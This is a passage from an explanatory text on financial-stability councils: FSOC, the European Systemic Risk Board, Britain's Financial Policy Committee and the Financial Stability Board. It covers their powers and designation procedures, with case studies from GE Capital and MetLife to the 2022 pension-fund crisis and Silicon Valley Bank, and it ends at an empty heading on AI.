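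Congress foresaw that the Department of Homeland Security's new mission might crowd out the old ones, so the 2002 law that created the department required it to keep the Coast Guard's existing functions intact. In 2005, two years after FEMA joined the department, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Freeman and Rossi list the federal response among the failures that critics blamed on poor coordination. The next year Congress partly restored the old boundary within the merged department by requiring it to keep FEMA as a distinct entity and giving FEMA back preparedness work that the department had moved elsewhere.

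It is hard to say how much damage the merger did, because Katrina would have tested any agency and we can't know how an independent FEMA would have responded. But the concern fits Biber's account of competing goals, since after 2001 the department's overseers watched its work on terrorism most closely.

The merger also left out the Drug Enforcement Administration, which stayed in the Justice Department, while the new department took over customs and immigration investigators who also pursued drug smugglers. Congressional auditors warned in 2009 that this split could lead to duplicated investigations and endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi call it "highly debatable" whether the merger made the government more efficient or effective.

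A merger simplifies the organisation chart more than it simplifies the work. If ten separate units all have to deal with one another, there are 45 pairs of units. Merging six of them leaves five agencies and only 10 pairs of agencies. But the original units still have to work together, with 15 of their 45 pairs now inside the merged agency and 30 still crossing a boundary between agencies.

One person can now settle disputes among the 15 units inside the merged agency and weigh one unit's costs against another's benefits. But arguments over priorities also move inside, where outsiders are less likely to notice a mistake. For example, when the FSA decided to review Northern Rock less often, the Bank of England was in a poor position to object because it no longer collected information on individual banks.

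## What financial-stability councils can and cannot order

A standing council leaves each agency's existing powers in place, so its influence depends on the powers its founding law adds. Governments made quite different choices after the 2008 crisis. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board the same year. Britain gave legal powers to a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England in the same reform that abolished the Financial Services Authority. The G20, a group of large economies, founded the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation between countries.

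| | FSOC (United States) | European Systemic Risk Board | Financial Policy Committee (Britain) | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Regulation 1092/2010 | Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012 | Charter of 2009, revised in 2012 |
| Voting members | Treasury Secretary (chair), eight heads of federal agencies, one insurance expert | Mostly the 27 national central bank governors; the president of the European Central Bank chairs | Six Bank of England officials (the Governor chairs), the head of the FCA, five outside experts | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 jurisdictions and the EU, plus international bodies |
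| Decisions | Majority; two-thirds including the chair to designate a firm | Majority; two-thirds to adopt a recommendation or publish a warning | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Consensus |
| Data | Can request it from members and, through a research office, require it from financial firms | Mostly aggregate data from EU and national authorities | The Bank's own data and what regulators collect | What members agree to share |
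| Binding powers | Can place a financial firm under the Federal Reserve | None | Can direct two regulators to use listed tools; sets one capital buffer | None |
| Secretariat | Small office in the Treasury | European Central Bank staff | Bank of England staff | Office in Basel |
| Accountability | Annual report and testimony to Congress | Annual report and hearing in the European Parliament | Published records, twice-yearly reports, parliamentary hearings | Reports to the G20 |

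FSOC also has five non-voting members, including state regulators, according to Faegre Drinker's *Financial Stability*. Its own staff is small for its wide remit. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the council approved a budget of $9.3 million for its secretariat and the office of its insurance expert. Most of the analysis therefore has to come from the agencies it is meant to coordinate.

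The U.S. Code's *Council authority* section allows member agencies to give FSOC information regardless of what other laws say about confidentiality. But it does not require them to, so an agency can still be slow or selective about what it shares. FSOC has more power over companies. Through the Office of Financial Research, a unit of the Treasury, it can require reports from bank holding companies and other financial companies, though it must first try to get the information from their regulators.

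One of FSOC's legal purposes is to identify risks that could arise "outside the financial services marketplace", so it can study a power cut or a faulty software update. However, it can demand reports only from financial companies, and those are also the only companies it can designate.

### How FSOC designates a firm

Designation is a formal decision that a firm is important to the financial system and must meet extra rules. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC place a "nonbank financial company" under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. Broadly, a nonbank financial company has at least 85 per cent of its revenue or assets in financial business and is not a bank holding company. AIG is a clear example of the kind of company Congress wanted to cover. CrowdStrike would not qualify, no matter how many banks use its software, because its own business is not financial.

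FSOC must find that the firm's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The Act lists ten factors to weigh, including exposures that don't appear on the balance sheet, links to other large financial firms and reliance on short-term funding. AIG would have raised concern on all three in 2007.

The review has two stages, according to FSOC's draft guidance in the Federal Register (2026). In the first, FSOC uses public information and information regulators already hold. It must notify the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to move to the second stage. The company may submit evidence, and FSOC does not name the company publicly.

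In the second stage, FSOC collects information from the company itself about matters such as its trading partners, funding terms and strategic plans. FSOC also consults the company's existing regulator and encourages it to use its own powers to deal with the danger. If FSOC still cannot tell whether a US company is a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company for that purpose alone.

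FSOC then votes on a proposed designation, which needs the support of two-thirds of the voting members serving at the time, including the Treasury Secretary. That means seven votes when all ten seats are filled and six when nine are. In either case, any four members can block a designation, and so can the Secretary alone. Nine voting members or their deputies attended the meetings of March and September 2026, and no one attended for the insurance expert's seat.

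A company that loses this vote receives written reasons and has 30 days to request a closed hearing. FSOC must hold the hearing within another 30 days, unless the company asks for more time, and must decide within 60 days after that. The final decision requires a second vote with the same majority. The company then has 30 days to sue in a federal district court, which can cancel the designation if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, a judge reviews whether FSOC considered the right things and reasoned properly, without deciding anew whether the company is dangerous. The insurer MetLife won such a case.

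The first notice period and the deadlines around the hearing add up to 180 days (60 + 30 + 30 + 60), not counting the in-depth review. The last stage of AIG's 2008 crisis took less than a week. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) act in an emergency before notice or a hearing, but normal designation is suited to calm years, when it is hardest to persuade anyone that a profitable company is a threat.

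After FSOC designates a company, the Federal Reserve writes the rules for it, including any capital requirement, and FSOC can only recommend what they should contain. FSOC must review each designation at least once a year and cancel it if the company no longer meets the legal test. This gives the company a reason to shrink or simplify, which may improve stability as much as the supervision would.

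### A recommendation that an agency may decline

Many dangers come from a practice that hundreds of firms share, so designating one firm would not help much. For these cases, section 120 of the Act lets FSOC make "comply or explain" recommendations to regulators, who must either follow them or give reasons for not doing so.

Before recommending a standard for a financial activity, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) must conclude that the activity could cause or worsen serious problems that spread among financial companies or markets. It must also consult the agency that regulates the activity and publish a draft for comment. Once FSOC issues the final recommendation, the agency must either adopt the proposed standard, or a similar one that FSOC accepts, or explain its refusal in writing within 90 days, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*. FSOC then reports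 the outcome to Congress. If the companies concerned have no regulator, FSOC can only recommend that Congress pass a law.

FSOC could use this procedure to recommend the payment-system backup described earlier, and the bank regulator could lawfully reply that the backup would cost banks more than it saved them. FSOC would have trouble answering. Section 120 concerns problems that spread through finance, so savings to hospitals and airlines are not an obvious ground for a recommendation. FSOC also says in its 2026 draft guidance that it will recommend only what fits the receiving agency's own mandate. The regulator's refusal would at least be on record, and Congress could overrule it.

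In most other respects FSOC cannot give orders to its members either. It can try to settle a dispute between agencies over jurisdiction, but under the U.S. Code its recommendation "shall not be binding" on them. The main exception is that FSOC can, by a two-thirds vote, set aside a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates products such as credit cards and mortgages, if the rule would endanger the banking or financial system. It still cannot make the bureau or any other member act. The House voted in 2017 to abolish the power to set aside rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*, but the bill did not become law.

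An FSOC official told members in December 2025 that the section 120 process was "rarely used", according to minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025). Agency heads meet every few months and have easier ways to press a point. The power may still influence them, since an agency could give way in private to avoid a public recommendation. Outsiders can't reliably tell how often that happens.

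### The American rules in 2026

Much of how designation works in practice depends on guidance that FSOC writes. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act does not define a "threat to the financial stability of the United States". FSOC issued its first guidance in 2012 and replaced it in 2019 and again in 2023. On 25 March 2026, it voted unanimously to propose another version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The draft mostly returns to the 2019 approach.

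Under the draft, FSOC would first look at activities across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with any danger. It would consider designating a single company only if that failed. The 2023 guidance has no such order of preference. A sensible argument for the change is that rules for one firm can push the same business to its competitors. But starting with existing regulators works badly when none of them has the power to act. The draft allows for this by keeping designation as a fallback.

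Under the draft, FSOC would also raise the threshold from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy to events that could do "severe damage" to the wider economy. The prospect of "significant damage", a lower standard, would be enough for FSOC to treat something as a risk and take it up with regulators.

The draft also requires FSOC to weigh costs and benefits before designating a company, and to assess how likely the company is to get into trouble. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, that Federal Reserve supervision would cut the chance of failure by a fifth, and that supervision would cost $300 million a year. If the firm would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the expected benefit is

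$500 billion × 0.01 × 0.2 = $1 billion a year,

and FSOC should designate it. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the benefit is only $100 million and FSOC should not. So the decision depends on whether the firm would fail once in 100 years or once in 1,000, and nobody can measure that with much confidence. Most people would have put AIG near the safer end in 2005.

FSOC seems aware of this difficulty. It says in the draft that it would assess each company as if the economy and the financial industry were already under strain, without having to show that failure was reasonably likely. It would also consider benefits it cannot quantify. The costs are uncertain too, because the Federal Reserve writes its rules for a company only after FSOC designates it. For companies that resemble banks, FSOC suggests using the cost of the rules for bank groups with at least $250 billion in assets.

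Two new steps would come before designation. After its first review of a company, FSOC would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to do it within 180 days. FSOC could also write to an agency about a risk and ask for a written reply with a plan and timetable. FSOC justifies this second step by citing the "coordination and collective-action problems" that arise when a risk spans several agencies. Asking one named agency for a plan is a reasonable answer to the volunteer's dilemma. But it would give FSOC no new power to compel action, and an agency that lacks authority would have little to put in its plan.

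Another change, which is harder to defend, would have FSOC treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. A weak economy does produce bad loans, but the change would give FSOC a second goal that would sometimes conflict with the first, since higher capital requirements can slow lending now and prevent a crisis later. Tirole's warning applies because FSOC could justify either stricter or looser rules in the name of stability, and Congress would find it harder to say that FSOC had failed. British law ranks the two goals by requiring the Financial Policy Committee to protect the financial system first and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy, including growth.

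FSOC acknowledges in the draft that the new approach's main drawback is that it may delay action on a threat that designation would handle better. Comments closed on 14 May 2026. FSOC was still working towards a final version in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. The published summary of its September meeting does not mention a final version. The 2023 guidance applies until a final version replaces it. Neither version binds FSOC, although it would have to explain any departure.

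### Warnings in Europe and directions in Britain

Under its founding regulation, the European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations, but it cannot designate a firm or order anyone to act. A warning describes a danger, and a recommendation also states what the recipient should do and by when. The recipient of a recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. The Board can address warnings and recommendations to the EU as a whole, to a member state, or to European and national supervisors. If it finds a justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet.

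FSOC can send its formal recommendations under section 120 only to financial regulators. The European Board has the advantage that it can also address a government, which may be able to change the law or make several ministries work together. But the Board can apply real pressure only through publicity, which is dangerous when a public warning about one country's banks might start the withdrawals that the Board wants to prevent. The Board decides case by case whether to publish, and publication requires a two-thirds vote.

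Britain's Financial Policy Committee can go further and give a direction, which is a binding instruction, to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, or to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Treasury first lists the permitted tools in an order that Parliament has to approve. These tools include limits on mortgages that are large compared with the borrower's income or the value of the home. The committee can then direct a regulator to use one of the listed tools. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable and cannot refuse by explaining why it disagrees.

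By law, the British committee can give directions that cover all regulated firms or a class of them, but not a named firm. FSOC's strongest power is to single out one company, but it cannot order a regulator to change a rule for the whole market. The British design suits dangers like that of the ten banks in the earlier example, while the American one suits a firm like AIG, whose business fell between regulators.

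The committee can only make recommendations on anything not on the Treasury's list. If it makes one to the PRA or the FCA on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulator must either follow it or explain why it has not. The committee can also make recommendations to the Treasury, for instance to add a tool to the list or bring a new activity under regulation. It can make recommendations to anyone else too, but a recipient such as a hospital regulator could ignore them.

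The Financial Stability Board has the least legal power of the four. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members promise to apply international standards and let other members review how well they do so. Yet its decisions can have large effects. Every year it lists the banks that matter most to the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital because governments have written that requirement into their own rules. A similar body in a field without national regulators would have nobody to carry out its decisions.

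### What a buffer of 1 per cent does

The Financial Policy Committee also sets one requirement itself, the British rate of the countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital that banks must build up in good times so that the authority can let them use it in bad ones. Neither the European Board nor FSOC controls this tool, because national authorities set the rate in the EU and the federal bank regulators set it in the United States.

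Suppose a bank has lent £60 billion in mortgages and £40 billion to businesses, all in Britain. Capital rules give safer loans a lower weight. If mortgages count at 35 per cent of their value and business loans at 100 per cent, the bank's risk-weighted assets are

0.35 × £60 billion + 1.00 × £40 billion = £61 billion.

International rules set a minimum of 4.5 per cent in the best form of capital, mainly shareholders' money, and a permanent buffer of 2.5 per cent. If no other requirements apply, the bank needs 7 per cent of £61 billion, or £4.27 billion. A countercyclical buffer of 1 per cent adds £610 million, raising the total by about a seventh to £4.88 billion.

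If the bank had £4.27 billion of capital, it could raise the difference by keeping profits or selling shares, or it could lend less. At 8 per cent, £4.27 billion supports only £53.4 billion of risk-weighted assets, so the bank would have to cut its business lending by about £7.6 billion. To make such cuts less likely, authorities normally give banks a year's notice of an increase. A bank that falls into its buffers does not have to close, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The rate depends on where the borrower is, so a bank with 70 per cent of its relevant lending in Britain and the rest in countries with a zero rate would face an overall buffer of 0.7 per cent.

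A cut takes effect immediately. If the committee reduces the rate to zero in a downturn, the bank can absorb £610 million of losses and still meet its requirements. If it has no losses, it can lend businesses another £8.7 billion.

Such a cut would have helped the ten banks, which had to sell bonds when a small loss took their capital to 4.04 per cent of assets, below the required 5 per cent. If one percentage point of that requirement had been a buffer, and an authority had cancelled it, 4.04 per cent would have been enough. No bank would have needed to sell, and the price would not have fallen further. The committee would still have to recognise the danger early enough to build up the buffer, and banks might hesitate to use the freed capital if they feared what investors would think.

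### Who should sit on a council

Nine of FSOC's ten voting members run a government department or agency. This helps the council, because they know their markets and control the staff who can act. A regulator who has voted for a measure is also more likely to carry it out, and FSOC needs that consent because it can compel so little.

Congress judges the agency heads on the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) mainly on how their own agencies perform. In the older of its two reports on FSOC, the Congressional Research Service attributes gaps and overlaps in US financial regulation partly to the agencies' different missions. Serving together on a council does not change those missions. Agency heads also have to vote on whether their own agency has neglected something, or whether a company it supervises should come under Federal Reserve supervision.

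The discussion of the 2026 draft illustrates this (minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026). William Pulte, whose agency oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said disruption to the nonbank lenders they work with would threaten the whole housing finance system. He gave this as a reason to avoid disturbing those lenders, but it is equally a reason to designate them. Lise Kruse, a state banking commissioner, emphasised the central role of state regulators. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, had earlier helped MetLife fight its designation and called the government's conduct an egregious abuse of power. The members still voted unanimously, so the discussion is weak evidence of how they would behave if their agencies had opposing interests.

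The Treasury Secretary's veto creates a different problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* warns that FSOC's structure may strengthen the Treasury's control over independent regulators and cause policy to reverse when leadership changes. But someone has to be able to settle disagreements, and voters hold an elected government responsible for a financial crisis whether or not it controlled the regulators.

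Congress tried to make FSOC's members answer for more than their own agencies. With each annual report, every voting member must sign a statement to Congress that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or say what more they should do. This makes it hard for members to claim later that a danger was outside their responsibility, but in a calm year they can easily sign the reassuring version.

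EU law requires members of the European Board to act impartially and solely in the interest of the EU as a whole, and forbids them from taking instructions from their governments. It is hard to know how much these rules influence a central bank governor voting on a warning about banks in their own country.

Outside experts, who have no agency to defend, hold five of the twelve votes on Britain's Financial Policy Committee. Only two members run a regulator that the committee can direct: the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority and the deputy governor responsible for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Governor, however, also chairs the PRA's main decision-making committee. The outside experts get most of their information from Bank of England staff, so they are better placed to stop a regulator from protecting its territory than to catch a mistake shared across the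 Bank.

All four bodies rely almost entirely on financial expertise. Their founding texts give no vote to regulators of hospitals, electricity or air travel.

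## What the councils have achieved

In the about fifteen years they have had their powers, the financial-stability councils have changed some firms and some rules. They have also seen dangers early without getting anyone to deal with them in time.

### Four designated companies

Between July 2013 and December 2014, FSOC designated four non-bank financial companies, placing them under the Federal Reserve. By October 2018 none was left.

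| Company | Designated | Ended | Vote to release | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Unanimous | The company had shrunk and changed its funding |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | 6 to 3, one member recused | Smaller exposures and a new analysis of withdrawals |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Unanimous | Mostly a new analysis of withdrawals |
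| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | None | A federal judge cancelled the designation |

FSOC had more lasting success with eight payment and clearing systems, which it designated in 2012 under a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

GE Capital is the best case for the tool. It was the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric (GE), and in 2012 it was financing 57 million consumers and 243,000 commercial customers in the United States. It raised much of the money by selling investors short-term debt called commercial paper. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016), it had $43 billion of this paper outstanding, more than any other company in the US market. If GE Capital had been unable to repay, the funds that held the paper could have taken losses and faced withdrawals, and other companies might have found it harder to borrow.

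In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. Including earlier sales, it disposed of about $272 billion of assets after 2012. Short-term funding fell from $98 billion to $14 billion, so the company would have had far less funding to replace if short-term lenders had panicked. By the end of 2015 no money-market fund held its commercial paper. FSOC voted unanimously to rescind the company's designation, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

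It is less clear how much of this resulted from designation. GE gave four reasons for the sales: markets had turned against large lenders without deposits, other owners would value some of the businesses more highly, prices were good, and GE wanted to concentrate on industry. It did not mention FSOC in any of them. The Federal Reserve had also supervised GE Capital before 2013 because GE Capital owned savings banks, so designation brought stricter rules but no new supervisor. However, GE had said it meant to seek release from designation, and the Federal Reserve postponed some of the new requirements until 2018 to give it time, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Most likely, designation strengthened an existing business case for the sales.

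The sales also moved loans to other owners rather than eliminating them. That can still reduce the danger, since a bank with insured deposits is less exposed to a run than a company that must renew its commercial paper every few weeks. A partial test came in January 2018, when GE disclosed that it would have to put about $15 billion into an old insurance business that GE Capital had kept. GE's shareholders lost money, but the short-term funding markets kept functioning.

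### AIG and Prudential leave

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's (FSOC's) release of AIG depended on how to count a vote. In September 2017 six members voted for release and three against, while the chairman of the securities regulator recused himself. The law requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving". If the chairman counted, six votes out of ten were too few; if he did not, six out of nine were exactly two-thirds. According to FSOC's minutes, the members met again a week later and decided, by the same six votes to three, that a recused member does not count as serving. The Treasury Secretary then declared AIG released.

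The three dissenters also had substantive objections, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) published. Richard Cordray, who headed the consumer finance regulator, argued that AIG had shrunk mainly because its business collapsed, unlike GE Capital, which had planned its own shrinkage. Figures from Christopher Giancarlo, the chairman of the commodity-futures regulator, support Cordray on the timing. Giancarlo put AIG's net liabilities on derivatives at $18 billion in 2007, $4 billion when FSOC designated the company and $2 billion in 2017, so seven-eighths of the fall came before designation. However, Giancarlo concluded that AIG had changed so much since 2007 that it no longer met the test, and he voted to release it. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, also voted for release.

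The main disagreement was over how AIG's customers would behave. Many life insurance policies and annuities (contracts that pay a regular income) let the holder take cash out early. Suppose an insurer owes 100 on such contracts and has 30 in assets it can sell easily. It can pay if customers withdraw 25, but if they withdraw 60, it has to raise another 30 by selling assets that few people want to buy in a panic, and other owners of those assets lose money as well.

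In 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) assumed that frightened AIG customers might withdraw their money whatever the penalties for doing so early. By 2017 it gave more weight to those penalties and to how customers had behaved when other insurers failed. Martin Gruenberg, the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, objected that those insurers were much smaller than AIG and had failed in milder conditions. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, but FSOC's original assumption also had little evidence to support it, because no insurer of AIG's size had ever suffered a full run by policyholders.

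Prudential had changed even less. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) accepted that Prudential was still the largest US life insurer, that its links to capital markets had not changed significantly overall, and that parts of its business were much the same as in 2013. It did have more assets it could sell quickly. The council released it mainly because a new analysis suggested that forced sales would not disrupt important markets. The National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* reports that this vote, too, was unanimous.

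The council was therefore wrong either to designate Prudential in 2013 or to release it in 2018. Later events do not show which, because the company has not come close to failing.

### MetLife in court

MetLife, another large life insurer, was the only one of the four to overturn its designation in court, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). FSOC had told the company in July 2013 that it was under review and designated it seventeen months later by nine votes to one, after twelve meetings and more than 21,000 pages of submissions.

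Judge Rosemary Collyer first rejected MetLife's argument that its foreign business did not count as financial, which would have put the company outside FSOC's reach. She then found three faults in the decision:

- **Vulnerability.** FSOC's own guidance of 2012 had listed three factors, including debt and existing regulation, as measures of how likely a company was to get into trouble. In MetLife's case FSOC simply assumed trouble and used those factors to judge how far it would spread. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.
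- **Damage.** The guidance defined a threat as one that would inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC added up what others stood to lose from dealings with MetLife, without estimating what they actually would lose. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".
- **Cost.** FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a Supreme Court ruling from the previous year, *Michigan v. EPA*, which had faulted an environmental rule for a similar omission.

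In estimating the damage MetLife's distress could cause, MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral that protected the company's trading partners. FSOC replied that if the partners all sold the collateral, prices would fall and spread the losses to others, much as in the earlier example of the ten banks. This reasoning was sound, but FSOC did not estimate the size of either effect, so the judge had no figures to check. She also remarked that FSOC's approach would have suited the law's other test, which looks at a company's size and connections without assuming distress, but FSOC had not relied on that test.

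The cost ruling is the most contested. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argued on appeal that FSOC could not weigh the costs because the Federal Reserve writes its rules for a company only after designation. Collyer had already answered in her opinion that FSOC was willing to assume the benefits of rules that did not yet exist. Both points are fair. A rough range for the costs would probably have met her objection, but it would also have given the company's lawyers more numbers to attack.

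No higher court decided who was right. The appeals court heard arguments in October 2016 and dismissed the case in January 2018, after the Trump administration chose to end the appeal, according to Fox Business' *Court Drops Government's Appeal of MetLife Case*. The two sides also asked for the original judgment to be vacated, but a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes that the court refused. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, but this one still had a large effect. In November 2017 the U.S. Department of the Treasury recommended that FSOC assess how likely a company is to fail and compare costs with benefits. FSOC put both steps into its 2019 guidance, and the 2026 draft brings them back.

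### Pressure on the securities regulator

FSOC has also influenced a rule for a whole market, though less formally. Money-market funds take investors' cash, lend it for short periods and traditionally promise that each share will always be worth $1. In September 2008 one fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers and could not keep that promise. Investors rushed to leave similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds.

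The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated money market funds. In August 2012 its chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan for stricter rules because three of the five commissioners would not support it. In November the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) used its "comply or explain" power to publish three draft recommendations to the SEC. One would have made the share price move with the value of the fund's investments, and the others would have required funds to hold capital against losses. The SEC proposed its own rules in June 2013 and adopted them in July 2014. They required a moving share price for funds that lend to companies and serve institutions, but not for those serving ordinary savers. FSOC never issued a final recommendation.

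FSOC's pressure was probably one of several causes of the SEC's change of course, and perhaps the one that set the timetable. The SEC had refused to act in August but was writing a rule within a year, which suggests that the threat worked. By then, however, the SEC also had a new chair, and its staff had completed a study that answered some of the reluctant commissioners' questions.

FSOC pushed a reluctant SEC to act, but the resulting 2014 rules were a compromise that left the danger of a run in place. They allowed a fund to suspend withdrawals when its easily sold assets ran low, which gave investors a reason to get out before that happened. When the pandemic reached financial markets in March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 per cent of the money in the main institutional funds within two weeks, and the Federal Reserve again had to support the market. The SEC removed the suspension provision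 in 2023.

### British pension funds in 2022

Britain's Financial Policy Committee had more legal power than FSOC and identified one danger four years in advance, but the Bank of England still had to intervene.

The danger came from the way many British pension schemes protected themselves against changes in interest rates. When long-term rates fall, a scheme must set aside more today for future pensions. Government bonds, known as gilts, rise in value at the same time, so schemes use them as a hedge. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts, so they invested through funds that borrowed to buy more, a practice called liability-driven investment.

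Suppose such a fund has £100 million of the schemes' money, borrows £200 million and buys long-dated gilts worth £300 million. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose roughly a fifth of their value. That leaves gilts worth £240 million and cuts the schemes' stake to £40 million, so the fund holds gilts worth six times the stake instead of three times. To get back to three times, it must repay debt, either with another £40 million from the schemes or by selling gilts worth £120 million. If many funds sell at once, gilt prices fall again.

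On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Long-term interest rates rose by more than a percentage point within days. Most pension schemes were better off on paper, because the cost of the pensions they had promised had fallen, but they could not raise cash as fast as their liability-driven investment funds needed it. Fund managers told the Bank of England that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by mid-October and had sold them all by January. The purchases worked against the Bank's main policy, because it was raising interest rates and preparing to sell gilts to fight inflation.

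In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee reviewed borrowing outside the banking system and warned that pension funds could face sudden demands for cash if interest rates moved sharply. It called for closer monitoring, and the Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes the next year, but no binding standard followed.

Each regulator had part of the problem:

- The Pensions Regulator oversaw the trustees who chose the strategy. Its job was to protect members' pensions, and it had no explicit duty to consider the gilt market.
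- The Financial Conduct Authority regulated the firms in Britain that managed the funds.
- Regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg were responsible for most of the funds themselves.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority supervised banks that lent to them.

The Financial Policy Committee could not give orders to the Pensions Regulator and had no authority in Dublin or Luxembourg. These limits only partly excuse it, because it could have publicly recommended in 2018 or 2019 that schemes and funds hold more cash. In March 2023 it recommended that funds be able to withstand a rise in rates of at least 2.5 percentage points. It also recommended giving the Pensions Regulator a remit to take financial stability into account.

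In the Bank's defence, 30-year rates rose more than twice as much over four days in September 2022 as in any other four-day period since 2000. A standard based on past experience would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Even so, a body responsible for watching the whole system found the weak point years early, which the Financial Services Authority and the Bank failed to do with Northern Rock.

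### A bank with one clear supervisor

Some failures in finance had little to do with gaps between agencies. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, put much of its deposit money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than nine-tenths of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers risked losing money if they waited to withdraw it. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

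The Federal Reserve and California's state regulator supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve could see the bonds and the uninsured deposits, and it had the power and the duty to act. In a review published that April, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, found that its examiners had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed looser rules for banks of its size, which followed a 2018 law.

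FSOC could usefully have asked earlier how many banks combined large losses on bonds with uninsured deposits, but it could not have examined Silicon Valley Bank or ordered it to raise capital. The bank's failure still became a systemic concern, because the government feared that customers of other banks would run too. Within two days the government had promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at a second bank, Signature. A council can therefore at best add to competent supervision of single firms.

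### Prevented crises and comparisons between countries

Defenders of the councils can fairly object that a list like this is biased, because a prevented crisis leaves no trace. But years without a crisis are only weak evidence that a council works. Suppose a country would normally have a financial crisis once in 25 years, and a good council halves the risk. The chance of getting through 15 years without a crisis is 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 74 per cent, with a good council and 0.96<sup>15</sup>, or 54 per cent, with a useless one. Someone who initially thought the council equally likely to be good or useless should, after 15 quiet years, put the probability that it is good at only about 58 per cent.

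However, there is usually other evidence of prevention. If a council has made a crisis less likely, some firm must hold more capital, borrow for longer or have left a dangerous business. GE Capital's accounts show such a change, and Prudential's show a much smaller one. In March 2020 Britain's Financial Policy Committee cut the countercyclical buffer from 1 per cent to zero, which the Bank of England estimated would allow banks to lend up to £190 billion more to businesses. That figure measures capacity to lend, and the government's loan guarantees probably did more to keep credit flowing. But the committee had built up the buffer in calm years and released it when the shock came, as intended.

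*New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (2019), by Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang, compares how 58 countries organise their work on financial stability. Most had set up a committee of several agencies since the 2008 crisis, but few of these committees controlled any policy tools or could require an agency to either follow a recommendation or explain why it hadn't.

In their second study, *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2020), Edge and Liang examined whether the design of a committee affects what a country does. They estimated how the probability that a country had used the countercyclical buffer varied with the committee's powers and the number of agencies on it, controlling for factors such as credit growth. Countries whose committees had stronger powers and fewer agencies were more likely to use the buffer, and responded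 more to rapid credit growth. The probability was higher still where the committee itself or the finance ministry set the buffer rate, instead of a central bank or bank regulator. They suggested that some of the weaker committees may be largely symbolic.

This is the best systematic evidence on the subject, and the individual cases are consistent with it. In the United States, for example, FSOC does not control the buffer, and the federal bank regulators had never raised it above zero when Edge and Liang wrote.

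The evidence does not yet show that strong committees prevent crises. Governments that worry about financial stability may both create strong committees and raise buffers, in which case the committee did not cause the decision. A country may also use the buffer badly, by raising it too late or without need. The sample of 58 countries is small. If, to take invented figures, 6 of 12 countries with strong committees used the buffer and 12 of the other 46 did, the difference would be 24 percentage points, but the usual margin of error would be about 31 points either way. The buffer applies only to banks, so the study does not show whether a committee can coordinate regulators of hospitals, power stations or software.

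### Growth, economic security and AI

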